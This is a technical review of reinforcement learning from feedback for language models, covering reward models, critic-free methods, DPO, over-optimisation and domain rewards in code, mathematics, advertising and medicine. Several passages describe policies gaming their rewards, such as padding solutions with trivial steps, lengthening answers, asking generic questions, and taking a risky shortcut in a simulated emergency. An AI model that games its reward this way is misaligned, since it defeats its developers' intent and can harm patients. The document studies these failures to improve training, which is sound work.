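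In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, which passes the policy's *hidden states*, the internal activations it computes while processing an answer, to the reward model through a small attention layer. After each policy update, training adjusts only this layer and the final scoring layer, which keeps the extra computation low. They added R2M to RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no critic. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark with a language model as judge, by between 5.2% and 8.0%, or between 2.9% and 6.1% after a correction for answer length. The gain on summaries was 6.3%.

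Those gains are useful, but R2M is limited in the errors it can correct because its training signal comes from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, Huang, Xia and colleagues train the reward model to prefer the answer it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. No human or gold model checks the pair, so if a bad answer scored highest, this step reinforces the mistake. The paper's theorem gives R2M a tighter upper bound on its error than an ordinary reward model, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

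### Accuracy and teaching value

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily a better one, although most of this work assumes it is. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, but the policy gradient does. In the earlier example, scores of 5 for "Canberra" and 3 for "Sydney" gave an average push of 0.48 on the log-odds. Scores of 3.01 and 3.00 rank the answers equally well, but the average push is only 0.0024.

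Rescaling the rewards would fix that case, but it would help little with a reward model that spreads its scores widely over answers the policy almost never gives and gives similar scores to the likely ones. Training speed depends on the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement, in either the proxy or the gold reward, grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

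They also construct an extreme comparison, using a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one whose accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers improves it much faster. With 1,000 possible answers, that limit is 0.2%. A reward model has exactly this accuracy if it ranks one answer correctly against all the others and gets every other pair wrong. The policy will still learn quickly to give that answer if it is a good one and the reward model scores it well above the rest.

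The comparison is about speed, and a policy that learns quickly from an inaccurate reward model may also over-optimise sooner. The proofs assume exact gradients, which nobody has in practice. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, though, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could produce a better policy than training on the ground-truth reward. The variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one model's likely answers well may hardly separate another's. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure this, so developers have to test a reward model with the policy they intend to train.

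## Removing the critic, or removing online sampling (2023–2024)

The remedies for over-optimisation left PPO's computing requirements about the same, and several increased them. In 2023 and 2024 researchers reduced these requirements in two ways. ReMax, RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ still sample answers from the policy and score them, but compute the baseline from rewards instead of training a critic. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) samples nothing during training and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons.

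### Why researchers doubted the critic

Critics were developed for reinforcement learning in settings such as games and robotics. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's answer with a game of StarCraft II. A game takes about an hour, involves chance events and gives rewards along the way, so a critic that predicts the eventual outcome saves time and averages out luck. A model with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually finishes an answer within ten seconds. Once the model chooses a token, the next state is fixed as the text so far plus that token, and the only reward comes at the end. The policy can therefore finish its answer quickly, and training can use the actual reward instead of a prediction.

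Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that the noise a critic removes matters most when a policy starts from random weights. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less noisy. To test this, they trained Llama-7B with PPO at four values of λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, and fell steadily as λ went down to 0. PPO's clip was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

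Some noise remained, however. When Li and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without a baseline, the gradients were very large and the rewards were poor. They attributed this to differences in reward between prompts. In one batch for a larger model, scores ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, so an answer's score depended heavily on the prompt. A method without a critic therefore still needs a baseline that adjusts to the prompt.

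### Four ways to replace it

ReMax uses the reward of the *greedy answer* $\hat y$, which the policy produces by choosing the most probable token at every step:

$$A=R(x,y)-R(x,\hat y)$$

The greedy answer doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples, so subtracting its reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the earlier example, the greedy answer is "Sydney", with a score of 3, so the advantages are +2 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The average push on the log-odds is still 0.48, and its variance is 0.35, compared with 4.2 without a baseline and 0.04 with the exact expected score as the baseline. This requires one extra answer per prompt, which the software generates and scores but does not train on.

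RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

The policy samples the other answers independently, so this baseline also leaves the average gradient unchanged. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes RLOO's advantage estimate as unbiased. Generating $k$ answers takes longer, but training uses all of them.

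GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics. It also samples a group of answers, but subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}$$

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which is used in PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so it does not affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward after each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after that token.

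REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch instead of over one prompt's answers. Hu (2024), in *reinforce plus plus*, first published it on 26 December 2024. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then applies

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation. One answer per prompt is enough, so it requires neither a greedy answer nor a group. A later variant first subtracts the mean for each prompt and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

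Suppose the policy gives four answers to a hard question, of which only the first is right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The batch contains one other question, an easy one, and all four answers to it are right. Without a KL penalty, the methods produce these advantages:

| Method | Right answer, hard question | Each wrong answer, hard question | Each answer, easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax, greedy answer to hard question wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
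| ReMax, greedy answer to hard question right | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.77 |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | 2.45 | −0.82 | 0 |

(For ReMax, the table assumes that the greedy answer to the easy question is right.)

The main difference between RLOO and GRPO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The difference in baseline matters less, because subtracting the mean of all four rewards gives 0.75 and −0.25, exactly three quarters of RLOO's values, and a change in the learning rate could make up for that. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and 7.9 under GRPO. A later version of the REINFORCE++ paper proves that the division also biases the estimate of the advantage, because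 each reward affects the standard deviation that divides it. The bias shrinks as the number of answers grows, which is the argument for normalising over a batch of perhaps 1,024 instead of a group of 4 or 8.

Normalising over the batch can add noise when the batch is small. In the example, REINFORCE++ reinforces every answer to the easy question, although the four rewards provide no basis for preferring one answer to another. These updates cancel out over many samples, but in a small batch they add the same kind of noise that Li and colleagues found in plain REINFORCE. The variant that subtracts the group mean avoids this, but it again requires sampling several answers per prompt.

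### The original comparisons with PPO

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a public helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogue dataset, in which people had marked the better of two replies. ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO, close to the 44% saving calculated earlier for a critic as large as the policy. On four 80 GB GPUs, PPO fitted only when the team moved its optimiser state to CPU memory. One pass over 33,000 samples took 2.9 hours with PPO and 1.8 hours with ReMax, which ran without that transfer.

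Much of this speed-up comes from the memory saved. Li and colleagues estimate that a PPO update takes the time of one generation and two training passes (one for each network), while a ReMax update takes two generations and one training pass. By this estimate, ReMax saves time only if generating an answer is faster than training on it. In the 1.8-hour run, the two generations took 9.2 seconds per batch and the training pass took 4.0, for a total of 13.2 seconds. PPO would take 12.6 seconds by the same formula if it had enough memory to avoid the transfer. ReMax's advantage would shrink further with long answers, because generation would take up more of the time.

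ReMax did not lower response quality compared with PPO. On 805 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, the ReMax model beat the supervised starting model 81.4% of the time, while the PPO model beat it 78.3% of the time.

Ahmadian and colleagues ran a broader test, on the HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference summary or with the reply that people had preferred. The win rates, in per cent, were:

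| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | learned network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | moving average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | other answer | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers | mean of other answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

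The vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic but uses it only as a baseline, with λ at 1 and no clipping. It did better than PPO on all three tests, so relying on the critic's predictions for unfinished answers probably hurt PPO on these tasks. Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards changed little. RLOO did better still with two or four answers per prompt, which take longer to generate than one.

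The size of PPO's deficit is less convincing. On dialogue with Llama-7B, the PPO model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. PPO's win rate of 32% may reflect bad tuning, or implementation details of the kind Engstrom and colleagues examined, as much as a weakness of the algorithm. Ahmadian and colleagues reported each method at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward and did not study over-optimisation.

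*DeepSeekMath* argues against using a critic because a critic is usually about as large as the policy, and because a single score at the end of an answer makes it hard to learn accurate predictions at every token. It does not directly compare GRPO with PPO on the same model. The team sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also rose on Chinese benchmarks outside the reinforcement learning data. In a separate experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than online rejection sampling, which trains only on the policy's correct answers.

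*DeepSeekMath* updated the policy only once per batch of answers, so the importance ratio was 1 at each gradient computation and clipping had no effect. The rewards came from a trained reward model, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as a method that doesn't require one. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority voting across samples, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of several samples was right. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training made the model more likely to give correct answers already within its reach, without improving its underlying ability.

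*REINFORCE++* (Hu, 2025) reports that its method took 42 hours to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 70,000 samples, compared with 60 hours for PPO. The paper also claims lower memory use but gives no figure. With a learned reward model on general prompts, models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers to earn reward, which happened less with PPO and REINFORCE++. With rule-based rewards for mathematics, REINFORCE++ and GRPO performed about equally.

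The later version of the REINFORCE++ paper compares the variant that uses a group mean with GRPO and a full PPO with a critic, on five sets of competition mathematics problems that the models solved with tools. The variant averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. About 70% of the variant's lead over GRPO came from AIME 2025 alone, and GRPO scored higher on AIME 2024. These results are weak evidence for a general ranking, but they suggest that a critic was not essential on these problems.

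Practitioners have kept using the group baseline, especially where a program scores the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, calls the critic a heavy burden in that setting because the team already generates many answers per prompt and can compute a baseline from them. Lambert recounts that several research projects after ChatGPT showed that REINFORCE-style methods were promising. The shift away from critics began before researchers ran the more closely matched tests of them in 2025 and 2026.

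### How DPO removes sampling

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO:

$$\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses to derive the method. Define a policy $\pi^*$ that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

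$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In the Australia example, with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, rewards of 5 and 3, and $\beta=1$, $\pi^*$ gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.83.

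For real answers nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the two log-ratios are 0.73 and −1.27, and their difference is 2, the same as the difference between the original rewards. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that needs only human comparisons:

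$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

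DPO training needs no critic, no separate reward model and no new answers. By the earlier memory estimate, an 8-billion-parameter policy and its reference model take 144 GB, half as much as PPO but only 16 GB less than ReMax or RLOO. Most of DPO's saving over those two methods therefore comes from not generating answers during training. Li and colleagues measured 1.4 hours per pass for DPO and 1.8 for ReMax, and the largest batch that fitted in memory was the same for both.

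*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and based the case for it on simplicity. Developers train with a standard classification loss and almost no tuning, and the paper reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods. This is a strong argument for a team that has a set of comparisons but no experience of reinforcement learning, because a PPO run can fail in many ways.

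The same simplicity limits what DPO can learn from. Li and colleagues point out that it can't use a reward model built by someone else, or prompts for which nobody has compared answers. To train with a domain reward such as a test result, developers first have to use it to form pairs of better and worse answers.

### DPO against PPO

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares models trained with each method across many datasets and evaluations. It acknowledges that DPO requires less computation, time and engineering, and identifies the training data as the main difference between the methods. PPO trains on answers from the current policy, while DPO trains on answers generated beforehand, so its data contains no information about the new answers the policy gives as it changes.

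*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates a weakness of DPO with an example of three possible answers. Suppose people prefer the first to the second, nobody has rated the third, and the reference model never gives the third. A policy that gives the answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the first answer is infinitely more likely than the second, even though most of the probability goes to an answer the data contain no information about. PPO rules this policy out because its KL penalty is infinite if the third answer has any probability, and it instead gives the first answer a probability of 1. Real language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the example shows that the DPO loss allows this failure, but not how often it happens in training.

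Studies comparing PPO and DPO on dialogue reached opposite results. Li and colleagues reported a win rate against the starting model of 78.3% for PPO and 68.3% for DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found DPO ahead, by 61.9% to 32.0% with Llama-7B and 39.0% to 29.2% with Pythia, though their summarization results were almost equal, at 66.6% for DPO and 67.6% for PPO. Both teams used the HH dialogues and GPT-4 as judge, but they compared the models' replies against different answers. The PPO baseline most likely explains the conflict. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama experiment, DPO's replies averaged 104 tokens and PPO's only 16.5, so the 30-point gap is poor evidence about a well-tuned PPO. Results are more consistent for methods that sample without a critic. RLOO with four answers beat DPO in all three of Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, and ReMax beat it in Li and colleagues' test.

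Developers can also train with DPO first and then use online sampling. When Li and colleagues started ReMax from a DPO-trained model, the win rate rose to 84.7%, higher than with either method alone.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO removes the separate reward model but still relies on a proxy, because it fits an implicit reward to a limited number of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported a slight fall in performance late in one experiment and gave over-optimisation as a possible explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found over-optimisation at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different losses on the same kind of comparisons.

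The DPO loss suggests two reasons. First, it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. If both probabilities fall by half, the loss stays the same and the lost probability moves to other texts, which may be ones that nobody has rated. Second, if a pair is always labeled the same way, raising this ratio always lowers the loss further, whatever the value of $\beta$. In PPO the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, but DPO has no separate penalty that could outweigh the gain from a higher ratio.

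Sampling new answers doesn't solve the problem either if the reward model stays fixed. Li and colleagues used ReMax to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 prompts, then fell to 92.80% with 40,000.

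## Turning the signals of a field into a reward (2021–2026)

The reward models in the previous sections learned from general human preferences between texts. Many fields have their own ways of judging work, such as tests in programming, answer keys in exams and click counts in advertising. A *domain reward* is a score built from such signals. Policy gradient methods can use a score from any source, so adding a domain reward to the training loop is easy, but it is much harder to design one that still measures quality once the policy is trained to raise it.

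### Metrics, unit tests and answer checkers

The oldest of these signals is the automatic metric. BLEU, long the standard metric for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. It needs a reference for every training sentence, and it gives important words no extra weight, which is a serious defect in radiology. If the reference report says "no pneumothorax or pleural effusion" and the model writes "large pneumothorax or pleural effusion", four of the five words match, but the model has reported a collapsed lung that the patient doesn't have. Metrics such as RadGraph F1 avoid this error by extracting the clinical findings from both reports and comparing them, but the extraction software makes its own mistakes.

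Unit tests can check a program without a reference solution by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. CodeRL, a method from 2022, gave a program −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. These graded rewards let the policy learn before any rollout passes every test. RLTF runs the tests during training and derives scores at several levels of detail, as described in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods (Wu, 2025). Someone still has to write the tests for each problem, and a program can pass them all but fail on other inputs.

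Test results and matches with an answer key are *verifiable rewards*, scores that a program computes by checking the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these rewards need problems whose correct answer is available, and that most of them score only the final result of a solution.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a model can learn from this simple kind of reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero from a pre-trained model without supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but the reasoning itself was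 not scored.

Training with GRPO raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. AIME suits a checker well because every answer is a whole number, so wrong reasoning rarely produces the right answer by luck. The reward didn't cover readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

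### Scoring each step

An answer checker gives a careful solution with a slip in the last line the same score as a wrong guess. A *process reward model* scores each step instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition math problems. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25. The team tested the model by having it pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, without using it for reinforcement learning. Its picks were correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers.

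*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the human labels with computed ones. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. If six of eight completions are right, the step is labeled 0.75, or 1 in a version where one right completion is enough. PPO with these step rewards raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

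Liu and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a step, which human labels measure, from its value, which automatic labels measure. The automatic label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so it depends on the model that writes the completions. A wrong step can get a high label because the model usually notices the error and corrects it, and a correct step can get zero because the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. Generating the completions also takes a lot of computation. OmegaPRM, a later method, reduces this by using binary search to find the first error, which takes about four checks in a 16-step solution. The definition of a step is also uncertain, because language models don't divide their reasoning consistently.

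Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome models for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes give better results there, and policies may severely exploit the noisier step scores. For example, if training adds up the step scores and a trivial correct step earns 0.9, a solution with 20 such steps earns 18 points and a solution with five earns 4.5. The policy can then gain more from adding trivial steps than from solving the problem.

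### Expert preferences and merged reward models

Many professional tasks have no answer key. Developers can ask specialists to compare answers, then either fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to their choices, as OpenAI did with its contractors, or train on the comparisons directly with DPO. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, consider human judgement useful for qualities that a fixed rule can't capture, such as how a clinician communicates uncertainty or shares a decision with a patient. They cite one team that compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on clinical tasks, and another that turned feedback on the diagnostic process into preferences for medical dialogue. Specialists' time is expensive, so these datasets tend to be small. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model trained on too few comparisons is barely better than chance.

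*DogeRM* (2024) adds field knowledge without new comparisons. Its developers take a general reward model and a language model fine-tuned for a field such as mathematics, both derived from the same pre-trained network, and average the weights they share:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{field}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

The merged network keeps the final scoring layer of the reward model. Unlike WARM, which averages several reward models, DogeRM combines a reward model with a model that wasn't trained to score. Merging takes almost no computation, but developers need some labelled comparisons from the field to choose $\lambda$. The merged model is also limited to what the two original models have learned, so it won't reflect the preferences of working clinicians if neither of them does.

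### A verifier for medical answers

Medical examinations have answer keys, but a program can't reliably check free-text answers against them because many conditions have several names. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to compare the model's final answer with the reference answer and return true or false.

They began with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA, which covers the US medical licensing examination, and MedMCQA. They discarded short questions and those that three small language models all answered correctly. They also removed questions without a single clear answer, using GPT-4o as a second filter. GPT-4o then rewrote the remaining 40,000 or so as open questions, so that the policy could no longer guess among four or five options.

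Half of these went into supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o attempted each question, and after a false verdict it had to revise its reasoning, for example by going back to an earlier step or trying a new approach. The team turned the successful attempts into continuous reasoning texts and trained the policy to imitate them. The other half served for PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response that skipped the reasoning. The small reward for wrong answers keeps the policy reasoning even on questions it can't yet solve. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were:

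| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| MedMCQA | 56.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 52.7 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 64.6 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| GPQA, genetics | 33.8 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| GPQA, molecular biology | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| Average | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |

PPO contributed 4.1 of the 8.5 points gained. It improved every score, which is good evidence that the model learned something general from the reward. But the largest gains came on the two GPQA sets, which have so few questions that the team averaged five runs. On the first three benchmarks, PPO added an average of 2.5 points.

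The verifier checks only the final answer, so a correct diagnosis earns full reward even if the reasoning is wrong. GPT-4o also filtered the questions, rewrote them, produced the example reasoning and judged the answers, so an error in its medical knowledge could pass through every stage. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses both weaknesses with Med-TIV, a verifier that looks up medical evidence while it judges the reasoning and writes out its criticism. The paper reports substantially better results than earlier verifiers on four benchmarks, all of which use written medical questions and don't measure patient outcomes.

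### Click rates as a reward

Behavioural data records what people did, so researchers don't need to ask them for a judgement. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used this data to train AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The raw signal is the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

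An advertisement's click rate depends on its images, audience and product as well as its text, so Meta's team used past advertisements for which the advertiser had tried several human-written texts and kept everything else the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views. The text with the higher click rate became the preferred answer, which produced about 7 million pairs for training a Bradley–Terry reward model. The team had also tried a model that predicted click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. PPO then maximised the Bradley–Terry model's score minus the usual KL penalty and a length penalty, which the team added because the policy tended to write ever longer advertisements.

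The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because the labels were noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points, nearly three times the true difference. The better text would come out ahead only about 64% of the time. More views reduce this noise, and training on 7 million pairs averages out much of it, so a reward model with low accuracy on single pairs can still help improve the policy. But more views don't correct a biased comparison. Meta's system was optimising delivery while it compared the texts, so different versions may have reached different people.

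In an unusually large trial from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to the model it was trained from, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that imitated curated advertisements. After adjustment for the advertisers' characteristics, the click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), up from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations but no more advertisements, which suggests that they accepted more of the model's suggestions.

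This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it comes from a randomised comparison of Facebook users' behaviour. It shows that click data and PPO together improved on imitation, but there was no third group that received, say, a DPO model trained on the same pairs, so it can't show how much PPO itself contributed. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

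Here too, PPO kept raising the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a small set of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data to choose an earlier checkpoint.

### Logs of expert conversations

Records of professionals at work contain another kind of behaviour. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients to teach a model which question to ask next and when to stop asking. Imitating the pharmacist's next sentence would penalise a good question that the pharmacist happened to ask two turns later. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, cuts each conversation at every turn and has a language model list the important facts that the pharmacist went on to learn. A new question earns $R_a=1$ if it aims precisely at one of these facts,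 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise and 0 otherwise. The decision to continue or stop earns $R_s=1$ if it matches the pharmacist's. Leaving out a term for format and length, the reward is

$$R=R_s\,(1+\beta R_a)$$

With $\beta=1$, a precise question at the right time earns 2 points and an irrelevant one earns 1. Even the best question earns nothing if the pharmacist already has all the necessary information.

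After GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precise questions rose from 13% to 41%, and its share of correct stops rose from 16% to 93%. With imitation, 8% of questions were precise and 74% of stops were correct. Without the reward for stopping, the model stopped correctly only 2% of the time. An automatic grader produced these scores, so they show that the model learned its reward, but are only indirect evidence that it helped patients.

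The developers at Alibaba then deployed a larger version in a medication service with thousands of daily users. Conversations there led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in a service staffed by people. That comparison used historical data rather than a randomised control group, and a sale doesn't prove that the advice was good.

The choice of facts could let the policy hack the reward. Pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine. If pregnancy is on the list of facts for many conversations, the policy can earn reward by asking about it in all of them, so Wei and colleagues avoided such generic facts. The logs also limit what the policy can learn, because the pharmacists usually finished within three to five turns and the policy earns no reward for asking a safety question that they left out.

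### Outcome rewards against credit for information

Learn-to-Ask works from recorded conversations because realistic simulated patients are hard to build. The advantage of a simulator is that the policy can ask questions no doctor asked in the recordings and still get answers. DoctorAgent-RL, which Murphy and Saenz describe, uses a language model as the patient and scores the policy on its diagnosis, the information it obtains and its adherence to protocol. If the simulated patient gives unrealistic answers, the policy learns to treat patients who differ from real ones.

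Murphy and Saenz gave up realism so that they could measure results exactly. Each simulated patient is a list of findings, marked present or absent, and a program looks up the ones the policy requests. In the diagnostic task, a policy based on the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model may ask about up to 18 findings before it chooses one of five actions. The reward is the value $U$ of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each of the $n$ questions. Because Murphy and Saenz know all the probabilities, they can compute the best possible strategy, which asks about 3.9 questions on average.

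The first version trained GRPO on this outcome reward alone. The second added credit for information. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the hidden condition after question $t$, a measure of how uncertain it still is. The training reward becomes

$$R=U-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_{t}\big(H_{t-1}-H_t\big)$$

Suppose a question moves the odds between two conditions from 50–50 to 90–10. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, a reduction of 0.37. With $\lambda=0.2$, the reward for this reduction is 0.074, which exceeds the penalty for asking the question, but with $\lambda=0.03$ it is only 0.011, which is less than the penalty.

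The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is $H_0-H_n$, the total uncertainty removed, although the paper calls this dense credit. GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole dialogue. The experiment therefore compares an outcome reward with and without a bonus for thorough investigation. It doesn't test separate advantages for good and bad questions.

All results below use the original reward, without the bonus, on 60 new cases. "Support" is the share of the 35 moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward. The middle rows give means and standard deviations over three training seeds, and the other rows come from a single run.

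| Diagnostic policy | Average reward | Support, moderate risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.38 ± 0.18 | 1.8 |
| With information credit | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Separate training for asking and deciding | 0.304 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

Outcome training raised the average reward partly because the policy learned to ask fewer questions. In one simulated emergency, the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained policy most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. This shortcut persists because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so failures on them hardly change the average. With so few high-risk cases, the study's figures for them are illustrative, not reliable estimates. The improvement on moderate-risk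 cases is better supported.

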